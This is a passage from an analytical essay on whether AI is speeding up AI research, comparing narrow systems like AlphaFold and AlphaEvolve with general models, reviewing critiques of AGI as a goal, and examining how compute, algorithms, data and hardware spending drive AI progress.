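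The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have relied far too heavily on benchmarks. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from scores on the Epoch index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's. This implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

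It may seem odd that agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours but have an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes. The reason is that their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A standard S-shaped curve through the two October figures in the table gives these estimates, and the same method works for March:

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
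| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of that data. Still, the October result is close to Naam's, and the comparison supports his claim that reliable performance has improved slowly. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones.

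Naam records three objections to his argument:

- **The Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison.** The 26.7 hours is a conversion from index scores instead of a direct measurement of real tasks, so any error in the conversion also affects the ratio.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls on it to do so.
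- **Some tasks may be impossible.** Researchers sometimes ask for things that cannot work. If that were true of a fifth of their requests or more, even a perfect agent could not do better than 80%.

The third objection weakens Naam's ratios the most, because a few impossible requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. It does much less to explain why agents succeed three times as often at monitoring as at writing code for running models. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can reliably do at work, but a factor of 33 or 133 is too sensitive to these problems to be a good measure of the gap. METR recognises that tasks with automatic scoring tend to be tidier than real ones, and has been working to improve its tests.

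### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another possible sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, when it learns to predict text. Engineers measure the model's loss, or log-perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen before.

In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

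Companies measure this loss before they apply reinforcement learning, so the arrival of reasoning models can't explain the fall. AI systems doing research are also unlikely to have caused the break in February, because OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, and agents did not work more hours than people until June.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply all that delayed work at once and train several larger models in quick succession. AI may have contributed more to the later models, but the public data do not separate its contribution from the backlog.

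The faster fall in loss has not produced an equally clear change in test scores. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a break at the same time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written answers, and that using them better can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

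*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different text, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Together, the measurements make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research. Agents now do a substantial amount of useful work at OpenAI, and Anthropic's progress is probably between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as it was. AI's share of that acceleration could be less than half or as high as METR's figure of 80%.

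A loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating even after the company stopped adding human researchers and compute. Neither company has tried stopping, and OpenAI's compute grew significantly over the period. A one-time gain is also not enough because, as Cotra's third step shows, AI has to provide a larger and larger increase in labour to maintain the doubled pace as ideas get harder to find.

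The benefit Anthropic's staff report from AI grew from about 4 times in the survey published in April to about 12 times in November. If the company's models improved at 29 points a year, they gained about 17 points over those seven months, so the reported benefit grew by about 7% per point. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration requires growth of about 15% per point, or about 7% if algorithms improve as fast as the higher estimate suggests. Whether the reported growth is enough therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right, and the surveys are also weak evidence.

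Some evidence suggests that compute is already scarce. In August OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute they used fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly switched to experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction, so they evidently had more experiments to run than they had compute for. A laboratory short of compute gains less from additional AI researchers. AI researchers may also run out of good ideas sooner than people do, as METR's agents did with NanoGPT.

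METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's next year of scores should help test this. A gain of about 29 points by October 2027 would suggest that the 2025 speed-up happened only once, while a gain of nearly 60 would mean that the pace had doubled again. To interpret either result, researchers would also need to know how much compute and how many people Anthropic had added.

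## Could narrower AI do the same work?

The systems that are speeding up AI research do not match people at every cognitive task, and AlphaChip can do only one, placing blocks on a chip. If systems like these can improve chips, software and security one field at a time, digital technology may not need AGI to drive it. If this objection is right, AGI could still speed up other technologies, but companies would have less reason to build it first.

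### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to AGI while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that would together do everything people expect of AGI. In *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service does a limited task with limited resources and time, whereas an AGI agent pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

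Drexler's AI services perform narrow tasks, though some require broad knowledge. His example is a translation system, which takes in one text, puts out another and stops. It may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only for translating.

He argued that services could also produce recursive self-improvement:

1. Assume that advances in AI can gradually automate any human task.
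2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI can therefore gradually automate AI research.

No step requires a single system that can do everything. One service could search for better neural network designs, another could test them, and a third could watch for faults in finished products. Drexler thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that an AGI agent that rewrote itself would be harder to build and would add little of value.

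Services also have practical advantages. A company can test a finished translation system thoroughly before release, because the system will not change itself afterwards. A maker of self-driving cars can train the next version of its software on data from its whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles of driving a day.

Drexler expected people to supply the fundamental new ideas for some time. Eventually, he expected the collection of AI services to include one for creating new services, which would interpret a customer's request, suggest designs, and build and test the result. The collection could then take on almost any task, and Drexler calls it "general intelligence" in his subtitle. He disagrees with AGI's promoters mainly about how to organise general ability, and he has little reason to reject the claim that AGI is the driver of digital technology.

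Many readers took Drexler to mean that engineers would train a new model from scratch for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that he overlooked foundation models, large models that companies train once and adapt to many uses. His later summary, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, takes account of LLMs but still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

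Events have partly supported Drexler's view. When a researcher at OpenAI asks an agent to monitor a training run, the agent does something much like one of the services he described. But the same kind of general model also writes code and answers questions, so the services are less separate than many of his readers imagined.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a strong example of what a narrow system can achieve. A protein is a string of chemical units called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists need to know it to understand diseases and design drugs. An average protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes, and checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe.

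Hassabis and Manyika discuss how AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins. DeepMind trained it on about 150,000 structures that biologists had already worked out, and it learned which folding patterns go with which amino acid sequences. It can therefore ignore nearly all possible shapes and predict a plausible one within seconds. The predictions were accurate enough for experimental biologists to use, and the work won Hassabis a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how pairs of molecules interact, including proteins with DNA. A living cell is much harder to model because its reactions form long chains involving many molecules.

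Hassabis looks for three features in a problem before using this approach:

- The problem has an enormous number of possible answers.
- There are enough data to learn which answers are plausible, or a simulator that can generate more.
- There is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game.

Narrower AI is well suited to some problems in digital technology, such as arranging the blocks on a chip. There are an astronomical number of possible arrangements, software can simulate each one, and designers can measure the length of the wires. It would do badly at deciding what kind of chip customers will want in five years, because there is no simulator and no agreed score for that problem.

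AlphaFold also depended on data from three or four decades of expensive laboratory work by other people. Building a separate narrow system for every technology would require comparable data, or a good simulator, for each one.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that combines general LLMs with an automatic checker written for each problem. It works by a kind of artificial evolution:

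1. A person writes a program that scores possible solutions, and supplies a rough first solution as computer code.
2. AlphaEvolve selects an earlier version of the code and shows it to an LLM, along with other attempts and their scores.
3. The LLM suggests changes.
4. The checker runs the new code and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions in a database and starts again from step 2.

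The original system used a fast LLM to produce many ideas and a slower, more capable one to produce occasional better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the LLM's changes to mutations and the checker to natural selection.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. It was the first improvement in 56 years that works for complex numbers and that programmers can apply repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

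Used repeatedly, the new method lowers the exponent for large tables only slightly, from about 2.81 to 2.79. The theoretical record was already 2.37, though the methods behind it are too cumbersome for practical use.

The engineering results are more directly useful. The table combines examples from Novikov and colleagues with later ones from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
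|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise have sat idle |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini, Google's LLM | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits, though other design software later caught the same fault |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less redundant writing of data |
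| Circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor | Errors ten times lower than with earlier designs |
| A model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| A model that plans the flow of power through electricity grids | Workable plans in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |

These figures come from Google and its partners, who chose which successes to publish. Large gains in one component can also become small gains overall. Gemini's training time, for example, fell by only 1%, which is about three days' progress if training algorithms become three times as efficient each year. However, AlphaEvolve needed only days for a job that had taken engineers months, and it can repeat the process on other code.

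AlphaEvolve's success is evidence partly for narrow AI and partly for generality. DeepMind had already built AlphaTensor, a specialised system for finding matrix multiplication methods. AlphaTensor had found a method with only 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1. Matej Balog, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, told VentureBeat that the team was surprised when the more general system did better (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*). When Novikov and colleagues replaced AlphaEvolve's mix of LLMs with a single small one, the results got worse. A broadly capable LLM therefore seems to help even with a specific problem.

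But AlphaEvolve is far from AGI. It works only on problems that a computer can grade, which rules out those that need manual experiments. People also have to define the problem, which can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption that lets computers process data without decrypting it. There too, a programmer starts by supplying expert instructions, sample code and a way to score the results.

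### The case for generality

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the classic argument for general methods in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claimed that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computing power had worked best "by a large margin". Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods such as search and learning keep improving as they get more of it.

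The machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied mainly on searching through enormous numbers of moves, whereas many researchers had tried to program in human understanding of the game. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* lists Go, speech recognition and computer vision as other fields where general methods worked better.

Sutton's lesson is about general methods, though, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, could only play chess. AlphaFold learned from data, but it can only model molecules. Sutton gives engineers a good reason to prefer learning to handwritten rules, but he does not show that they should build one system for everything.

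To argue that narrower AI could not do the same work, promoters of AGI need evidence of transfer, meaning that ability in one field carries over to another. The OpenAI model that refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances is a good example, since it applied a method from number theory to a problem in geometry. A specialised geometry system might never have used that method. Google's Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, achieved top results in a mathematics contest and later in a programming contest. Experts then directed its work on research problems in mathematics, physics and computer science (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026). However, these fields all rely on formal reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence of transfer to work such as running a network or managing a factory.

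General ability also helps with combining specialised tools. A chip company might have one AI to write circuits, another to place them and a third to look for security holes. If the placement tool moves two circuits too far apart, someone has to decide whether to move them back, redesign one of them or accept a slower chip. If such decisions take up a fifth of the project's time and people still make them all, the project would be only five times as fast even if the specialised tools did everything else instantly. DARPA's programme in the 1980s had a version of this problem with the components it never connected.

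Drexler answers that coordination can be a service too. This is reasonable, but a service that coordinates chip designers, programmers and security specialists has to know a good deal about all their fields. The more kinds of work it can coordinate, the more it resembles a general system. It still need not be an AGI, because a coordinator for chip projects does not have to match people at writing novels or teaching children.

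General systems can also use narrow ones. LLMs alone are mediocre at chess, but an agent that can download and run a chess program plays better than any person. Developers therefore don't always have to choose between general and narrow AI, since a general model can supply the judgement and use specialised software for the parts that software does best.

### A test at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a rough comparison between specialised and general AI, because DeepMind entered specialised systems in 2024 and a general LLM adapted for reasoning in 2025. Contestants are among the best school-age mathematicians in the world, and about 8% of them win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). The comparison draws on *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025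 International Mathematical Olympiad* (Notebookcheck, 2025) and *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* (VentureBeat).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Score out of 42 | 28, silver standard | 35, gold standard |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Language of the proofs | A formal language, after experts had translated the problems | Ordinary language throughout |
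| Time | Several days | Within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours |

An OpenAI model also scored 35 in 2025 and solved the same five problems as DeepMind's model (Willison, 2025). Two companies reached the same standard with general models in the same summer, so the result is less likely to have been luck.

The test was not controlled, because the problems were different each year and AI of every kind had improved in the meantime. A specialised system built in 2025 might also have won gold. Willison calls Deep Think a custom research model, so it was not an ordinary chatbot either. The speed and the lack of translation are probably better evidence for generality than the seven extra points, because they removed work that people had previously done for the machine.

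In 2025, Hassabis wrote that Deep Think worked "end-to-end in natural language", but in his later conversation with Manyika he said that it converted each problem into a formal language. The formal-language description fits AlphaProof, and the endnote at that point in the conversation cites a paper on formal reasoning, so he or his editors may have mixed up the two systems.

Formal language is still important in mathematics. When a general model writes a proof in ordinary language, someone has to read it to check it, and nobody could have read the whole Riemann proof, which a general model produced using Lean. Like AlphaEvolve, that result suggests that the best system for many purposes is a general model with a narrow checker.

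### Is human intelligence general?

In late 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence and called the concept "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people only seem general to themselves. Computers easily beat them at chess because human brains cannot hold enough positions in memory to search through moves well. He also said that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what a cat can.

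Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would be the best possible at everything, which no finite system can be. Hassabis accepted that any real mind must specialise to some extent. He called the brain general because it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm. As for chess, he was more impressed that people had invented it at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

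The argument from Turing machines is weak. With enough time and memory, an ordinary laptop could also run any algorithm, but that is little evidence of what it can learn from a realistic amount of data. Hassabis's point about invention is better because it is based on what people have actually done.

Even if LeCun is right that human intelligence isn't general, his argument does little to weaken the case for human-level AI as the driver of digital technology. People invented chips, encryption and the web with the intelligence they have, and a machine that matched it could do the same kind of work. His chess example supports the case for narrow AI, since it shows that a machine can beat people at a task without resembling them. He also thinks that LLMs alone will never lead to human-level AI, but that is a separate claim about how hard it is to build.

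### Should AGI be the goal?

Even if general systems are useful, AGI may be a bad goal for research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues identify six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals and wrongly believe they agree. The others include weak science, hidden value judgements, and the exclusion of outside experts and of communities that AI will affect.

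The trap most relevant to engineering is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the postponed work becomes harder later. A system advertised as able to do anything has no normal operating conditions under which engineers can test it, as they would test a pump.

Another trap is a "goal lottery", in which luck or money determines what researchers pursue. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of neural networks, which the field neglected for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. They recommend setting more specific goals, trying a wider range of approaches and involving more people in choosing them. Computing power, for instance, could be spread more evenly among different kinds of AI research instead of going mostly to AGI.

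The example of expert systems supports variety in research, but it weakens the case for replacing general systems with specialised ones, because expert systems were narrow and the neglected approach led to today's general models.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether better definitions of AGI would solve the problem. They admit that they cannot rule this out, but they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals, and that the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix. The second point is persuasive after the announcements of 2026, when company leaders declared that AGI had been achieved without agreeing on what it was.

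In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to treating AGI as a clear endpoint. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect no particular level of ability to mark AGI's arrival, and they expect its effects to be gradual because companies will still have to develop products for each field, retrain staff and reorganise their work. In their view, a declaration of AGI therefore gives a business no reason to change its plans.

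Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that no clear line marks the arrival of AGI, but a technology can be powerful without one. Computers, for example, became important without any single day marking the change. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* responds to an interview in which Narayanan described AI that company heads could consult on most of their big decisions. It argues that such a system would be AGI or very close to it. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that recursive self-improvement might happen and could have sudden effects. Because it could come before AGI or long after it, they recommend watching for it directly.

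The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are more hostile, arguing in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term "AGI" is vague in ways that suit the people selling it. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by its ability to make $100 billion in profit. In their view, the promise of AGI attracts private and public money, helps companies avoid regulation and draws attention away from present problems. Their example is Eric Schmidt, who suggested that AGI would deal with climate change and that people should not worry about AI's own emissions.

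This is a fair warning about motives, and a company that can define AGI to suit itself can also declare success when it likes. But sellers would have the same motives whether or not the technology was useful. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, and doubt that such programs can do science on their own. That description looks much less convincing now that general models have helped to prove some of the hardest conjectures in mathematics. Their doubts about social problems hold up better, because success in mathematics does not solve problems such as homelessness.

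### Are general systems cheaper?

Supporters of general AI can answer these critics that a general system may be the cheapest way to reach many specific goals, including the ones critics would rather fund directly. Suppose that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $100,000 to adapt to each use, while a specialised model for each use costs $5 million. At these invented prices, the general model becomes cheaper after about 200 uses. For 100 uses, it would cost $1.01 billion, compared with $500 million for specialised models. For 1,000 uses, it would cost $1.1 billion, compared with $5 billion.

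Google applied AlphaEvolve to databases, quantum circuits, power grids and its own chips, which suggests that one system can have practical uses in many fields. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, announced that cloud customers could use it too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mentions open-source systems of the same type, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Other organisations can therefore build on general LLMs without paying to train their own.

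Narrow systems keep an advantage where the necessary knowledge is not in text or code. A general LLM could not have replaced the thousands of laboratory measurements behind AlphaFold. A small specialised model may also be cheaper to run if a company uses it billions of times a day. But general AI can help build such models, as AlphaEvolve did when it improved models for DNA sequencing and power grids.

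The cost argument supports broad systems more than it supports AGI. Google got these results from LLMs that, by Hassabis's account, were not close to human-level intelligence. Each further gain in generality is worth adding only if its benefits justify its cost, and the last abilities needed to turn a broad system into an AGI may be expensive to add and of little use to a chip designer. They would be worth more if they included posing good questions and defining problems, which people still have to do when they use AlphaEvolve.

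## Does AI drive digital technology, or the reverse?

The general models behind AlphaEvolve and Deep Think depended on older digital technologies, including cheap chips, text from the web and mature programming tools, which people had developed mostly for other purposes. AGI may therefore depend on progress in digital technology as well as drive it.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are the clearest example of digital technology driving AI. Nvidia designed them for video games, where a computer must do the same simple calculations for millions of pixels at once. Training a neural network also takes huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom.

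The web was just as important for LLMs. Filtered web pages supplied about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Programming tools such as PyTorch also made experiments much easier by automatically working out how to adjust each number in a network, which researchers once had to do by hand.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this dependence in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if a rival idea is better.

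Neural networks are her main example. By the 1980s researchers had the basic method for training networks with several layers, but processors then did calculations largely one after another and were far too slow. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

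Hooker's argument explains the timing of AI's progress better than it explains who was responsible for that progress. Nvidia had been selling GPUs for more than a decade before AlexNet, and someone still had to see what else they could do. But the argument undermines the idea that AI advanced mainly because researchers became cleverer. It also raises the possibility that a better approach to AGI exists but runs badly on today's chips.

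### How much of AI's progress comes from compute?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading LLMs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The uncertainty is fairly small, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Better algorithms and data add to this by letting a company reach the same level of ability with less compute. Researchers multiply the two to get "effective compute":

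effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is much harder to measure. Anson Ho describes two methods in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). One is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how quickly that amount falls over time. The other is to fit an equation relating scores to compute and release dates across many models.

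Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. An influential paper he co-wrote in 2024 had put it at three times. Because the two factors multiply, their shares can be compared by counting doublings. Fivefold growth in compute is about 2.3 doublings a year, which gives these results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings a year | Compute's share of progress |
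|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 1.0 | 70% |
| 3 times (the 2024 estimate) | 1.6 | 59% |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 3.3 | 41% |
| 50 times (high end) | 5.6 | 29% |

Compute could therefore account for anything from under a third of recent progress to more than two-thirds. The range is so wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few models to compare. Comparing so few can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain in efficiency were repeated every month, it would compound to 244 million times in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025, avoids such results but still estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times per year.

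Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They fitted an equation to the test scores of 809 models, with terms for compute, release period and developer. By their estimate, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. They attribute 80–90% of performance among the best models of the day to compute.

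That share depends heavily on which models they compare. Their frontier runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, while shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold rise. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, before their first period ended. At Epoch's growth rate, frontier compute would have risen 25-fold in two years, and compute would account for about 60% of the combined gain from compute and shared algorithms.

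### Why the two are hard to separate

Some algorithms become valuable only when there is enough compute to run them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together the measured improvements increased efficiency less than tenfold.

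The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's LLMs. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy level of text prediction, and 29 times as efficient at a harder level that took more compute to reach. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the gain from the early form of the transformer alone was about 350-fold.

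With little computing power, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would give in the same time. Much of the gain attributed to algorithms in the table above may therefore have come from bigger computers, which strengthens Hooker's case. The transformer also suits GPUs because it can process all the words of a training text at once, an advantage the experiment didn't measure because it counted arithmetic operations.

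The result is suggestive but uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a leading 2023 model, and extrapolating that far greatly magnifies any small error in the trend. Ho also points out that AI improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale.

Better data may be the missing part of the explanation for AI's progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer data came from wider searches of the web and better filtering, so this part of AI's progress also depends on the web, an older digital technology. However, companies increasingly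 train models on text generated by other models.

Nearly all these estimates use models from before 2026. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February, which could mean that the balance has changed. gw suspects that OpenAI had also accumulated spare compute, in which case both factors jumped at the same time.

### The falling cost of AI

Algorithms look more important when progress is measured by the price of an existing ability rather than by the best ability available. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6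 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and slows to a factor of about 5 a year after two years. Competition probably explains some of the early fall, since the first company to offer an ability can charge extra for it. Nils Lehr, an early commenter on the article, asked how far investors were subsidising the prices by covering AI companies' losses.

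Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found a smaller overall decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they looked at open models, which face strong competition because any company can run them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they were left with a threefold yearly decline, which they credit to better algorithms. Algorithms had therefore cut prices more than chips or competition had.

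Meanwhile, running the best models became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because they were larger and wrote more before answering. On the same science questions, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending per question. Compute does more than better algorithms to improve the best models, while better algorithms do more to lower the cost of matching last year's best. Cheap AI is the easiest for other digital technologies to use, because a software company can build it into an ordinary product.

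### What AI spending does to hardware

According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year. Multiplied together, these roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Cheap hardware made modern AI possible, but cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of this growth, measured in doublings. The rest came from companies spending more because they expected AI to repay them.

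Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. The other $8 billion or so came from the rest of its business, including the video game market that funded the first GPUs.

The money also goes well beyond processors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% early in 2024. Hardware makers now design for AI, which once relied on hardware built for games. They have begun to favour faster memory and better connections between chips, because agents depend on both. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing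 capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Cloud companies can no longer easily pay for all this from their earnings. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year.

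It is less clear that this spending has made chips improve faster. Quarterly spending on the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data rose about fifteenfold after inflation, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, and bought far more chips. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year over that period, with no obvious change from the longer-run rate. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100, from 2016, which is also an improvement of roughly 49% a year.

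This comparison may understate engineering progress because it uses the prices customers pay, and Nvidia can charge high margins while chips are scarce. Google's TPU v6e, for example, delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025, largely because Google pays close to the production cost.

### Does AI take resources from other technologies?

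High demand from AI companies helps other technologies if it pays for factories and inventions that those technologies can also use, but harms them if AI companies outbid everyone else for a fixed supply. In 2026 the harm was easiest to see in memory chips.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were this stacked memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to a processor, not the processors themselves. The few companies that make stacked memory also make conventional memory, and they responded by moving production towards AI. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional memory would rise by 55–60% in a single quarter. A month earlier Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, had announced that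 it would stop selling its Crucial memory to consumers so that it could supply bigger customers.

Every laptop, phone and games console needs memory, so this shortage raises the cost of most other digital devices. High prices also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which could eventually make memory cheaper. But new factories take years to build, and in November 2026 Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips "continues to outstrip supply".

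The pattern is similar for electricity. PJM, which runs the power grid for all or part of 13 states in the eastern US, pays generators to guarantee they will be available. For the year beginning in June 2026, the price was about $329 per megawatt-day, up from $29 two years earlier. PJM's independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Other users of the grid also pay the higher price, including data centres that do no AI work.

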